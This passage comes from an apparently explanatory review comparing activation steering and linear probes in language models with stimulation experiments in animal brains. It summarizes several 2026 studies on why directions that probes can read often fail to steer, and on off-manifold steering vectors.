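The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output overall. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept already is as the next word. If the concept's tokens have a total probability of P, this factor equals √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.1 when P is 0.01. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favors the concept's tokens or others.

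Shafran and Geva tested the formula with mean-difference vectors for 50 concepts, in four model families and 16,000 passages of text. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that pushing the model toward a concept made it express that concept less.

Extra motion influenced monkeys' decisions less when the monkeys had nearly made up their minds. Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they steered language models toward "unknown" on factual questions. Among questions the models got wrong, abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points if the wrong answer had varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points if the model had kept repeating it. In two of the three models, random pushes also had more effect on the unstable answers, so changing an unstable answer with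 one vector is weak evidence that the vector's particular direction matters.

The best direction for promoting a concept also changed with the context. For most models, the best directions for the same concept in two different passages had a cosine below 0.2. In the brain, r seemed to depend on which sense the monkey was using and how engaged the mouse was. A language model with fixed weights shows the same dependence, so it can arise without learning or arousal. Later layers combine h with the rest of the passage, and any nonlinear circuit that does this can have a different r in each context.

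Shafran and Geva then used capacity to build a probe that steers better. For each concept, they calculated which directions affected the output most, on average over many examples, and kept up to 128 of them. They then trained a probe whose weights had to be a combination of these directions. These "causal probes" classified 90.4% of texts correctly, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. But the median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma.

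An ordinary probe therefore gets some of its accuracy from directions that have little effect on the later layers, like the second neuron in the two-neuron example. The improvement is less impressive because the mean difference often steered about as well as the causal probes without any of this calculation. But it still shows that the part of w that fails to steer is largely the part with little downstream effect.

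### Signals that a probe can read but a push cannot use

Steering with a mean difference does not always work either. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the realization effect, in which people take more risks after a loss on paper than after one they have already settled. They computed the mean difference between matched prompts about open and settled outcomes in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. This direction ranked the two versions correctly 91% of the time on new pairs of prompts, and 81% of the time on the prompts that asked for a bet.

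They then pushed the model's activations along the direction while it chose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change in both answers was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when the push pointed toward "settled" and by 12 francs when it pointed the other way. If the direction controlled the wager, opposite pushes should have moved the wager in opposite directions.

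The push may have been too weak. Walsh and Barkett argue that the missing reversal also rules this out, but a weak push would leave only random changes, and those can have the same sign in both cases. They tried only one layer and one token position, so a different setting might work. There is better evidence for the null result in the model's behavior without steering. Within matched pairs of prompts, a larger difference along the axis did not go with a larger difference in the wager, so the model did not seem to use this information for its bets.

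Answer correctness is another signal that is easier to read than to use. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model with 3 million parameters to solve puzzles by combining six numbers to reach a target. The model wrote out its search step by step and could back up from dead ends. Near the end of a search, a probe ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones about 94% of the time.

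The researchers steered with probe weights, mean differences, and vectors optimized directly to make correct final answers more likely. On 256 new puzzles, steering attention heads, a component within each layer, at best fixed five answers and spoiled three or four. Pushing along probe weights in all 22 heads fixed three and spoiled seven. More frequent steering changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. The test was large enough to detect a gain of about five percentage points, but not a gain of one or two.

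One likely reason is that each puzzle needs different steps. A vector averaged over many correct solutions may indicate that the search is going well but contain no information about which two numbers to multiply next. Of the reasons listed earlier for a dimension being inert, this is closest to a signal that follows the decision. Truthfulness may be easier to steer because the model often has both the true answer and the popular misconception available, so steering only has to shift the choice between them.

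*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a similar failure in a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. Early in the model's reasoning, a probe comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, but none consistently produced more correct answers. One trained method raised the model's reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random direction of the same size. Steering with zero strength reproduced the original output exactly, so the procedure itself was sound. However, these evaluations were small.

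### Pushes far outside the natural range

A steering vector that works may still create activity that never occurs naturally. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared a kind of averaged task vector with the activity that prompts produce without steering. They gave models shuffled examples of a task, which hid the task, and used the vector to restore the right behavior. The task was putting verbs into the past tense for a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish for a Llama model.

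The vectors worked well only when they were much larger than the typical difference between the activity for shuffled and correct examples, 77 times as large in Qwen and 26 times as large in Llama. Vectors about as large as that difference had little effect. When the researchers copied the exact activity from a correct prompt into one layer at the final token, they got less than 2% of the improvement they got by copying the activity into that layer and all later ones.

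Jazayeri and Afraz would call the copied activity an on-manifold push. Its failure illustrates the weakness they acknowledge in their scheme, which is that a pattern can be natural for one part of a system but unnatural for the whole. The final token had the right activity at one layer, but the other tokens still carried information from the shuffled examples, and later layers used that information too. The huge vectors presumably overwhelmed it, so their success doesn't show that the model normally performs the task this way.

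Shih and colleagues also found that an edit of natural size worked. They trained a model to track the state of a small system through a series of moves, writing down the state after each one. They then shifted the model's internal activity at a written state by the average difference in activity between two states, leaving the visible text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the edited value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after equivalent edits in random or orthogonal directions. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly, so the edit had given the model a value to compute with rather than just favoring one output.

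This is stricter than most tests in animals, where experimenters usually check whether behavior shifts in the expected direction but not whether the brain then uses the imposed value correctly. Steering can also work without a huge vector. In one of Srivastav's experiments, a steering vector equal to the natural gap between Spanish and Chinese switched the language completely. He applied it late in the network and at every new token, which left less conflicting information to overcome.

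### How far the comparison with brains holds

Few of these researchers present their work as a version of a neuroscience experiment. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces steering to linear probes and word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, so its resemblance to microstimulation may not come from a shared origin. Sadeghi and Becker do draw on neuroimaging for one mathematical result, and Nwadike and colleagues cite human studies of confidence and problem-solving as motivation.

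*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) draws the comparison most directly. The researchers modeled their task on experiments in which animals use their confidence to decide whether to take a test, much like the monkeys with the "sure bet" in the MT experiments. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and could abstain. The researchers computed the mean difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials and added it to the model's activations. Steering moved the abstention rate between 66.5% and 7.0%.

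The effect is large, but it may not come purely from confidence. The researchers defined confidence as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, and they measured activity just before the model responded. Their vector could therefore include a direct tendency to answer or abstain, which would make it partly a choice axis. One reason to suspect this is that *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) found that the strongest steering vectors come from moments when a model is about to produce the behavior. The choice axis in motor cortex was also most effective just before the response.

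The practical differences between the two kinds of experiment are large:

| | Language model | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Push | Any vector, set exactly | Mostly excitation, with unintended effects on other cells |
| Comparison | The same prompt with and without the push | Different trials, never in quite the same state |
| Controls | Many random directions and strengths | A few patterns per session |
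| Recorded activity | All of it | A small sample of neurons |
| Adaptation | None while the weights stay fixed | Possible within minutes |

Adaptation matters most when interpreting null results. When the effect of suppressing MT faded over a session, the monkey's brain had probably begun to rely on other neurons. A model with fixed weights doesn't change between prompts, so repeating a push across prompts doesn't weaken its effect. The model also can't learn to detect the intervention, whereas mice learned to detect the laser. Kirin tried to teach a model something similar by training a small add-on so that a fixed push would accompany correct answers. Applying the push gave no clear improvement on 90 new questions.

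Perturbations of language models are hard to interpret even though researchers can see every number inside the model and control it exactly. As in animals, there are redundant signals, context-dependent readouts and responses to unnatural activity. The findings in animals are therefore less likely to be only side effects of crude tools.

In language models, correcting a decoder for covariance made it more accurate but mostly made its direction worse for steering. If the same holds in the striatum, ensembles with equal tuning should add similar force to a movement even when their decoder weights differ. This prediction could easily fail, because trial-to-trial noise in neurons differs from variation between texts, and a brain might have learned to cancel noise that a language model never has.
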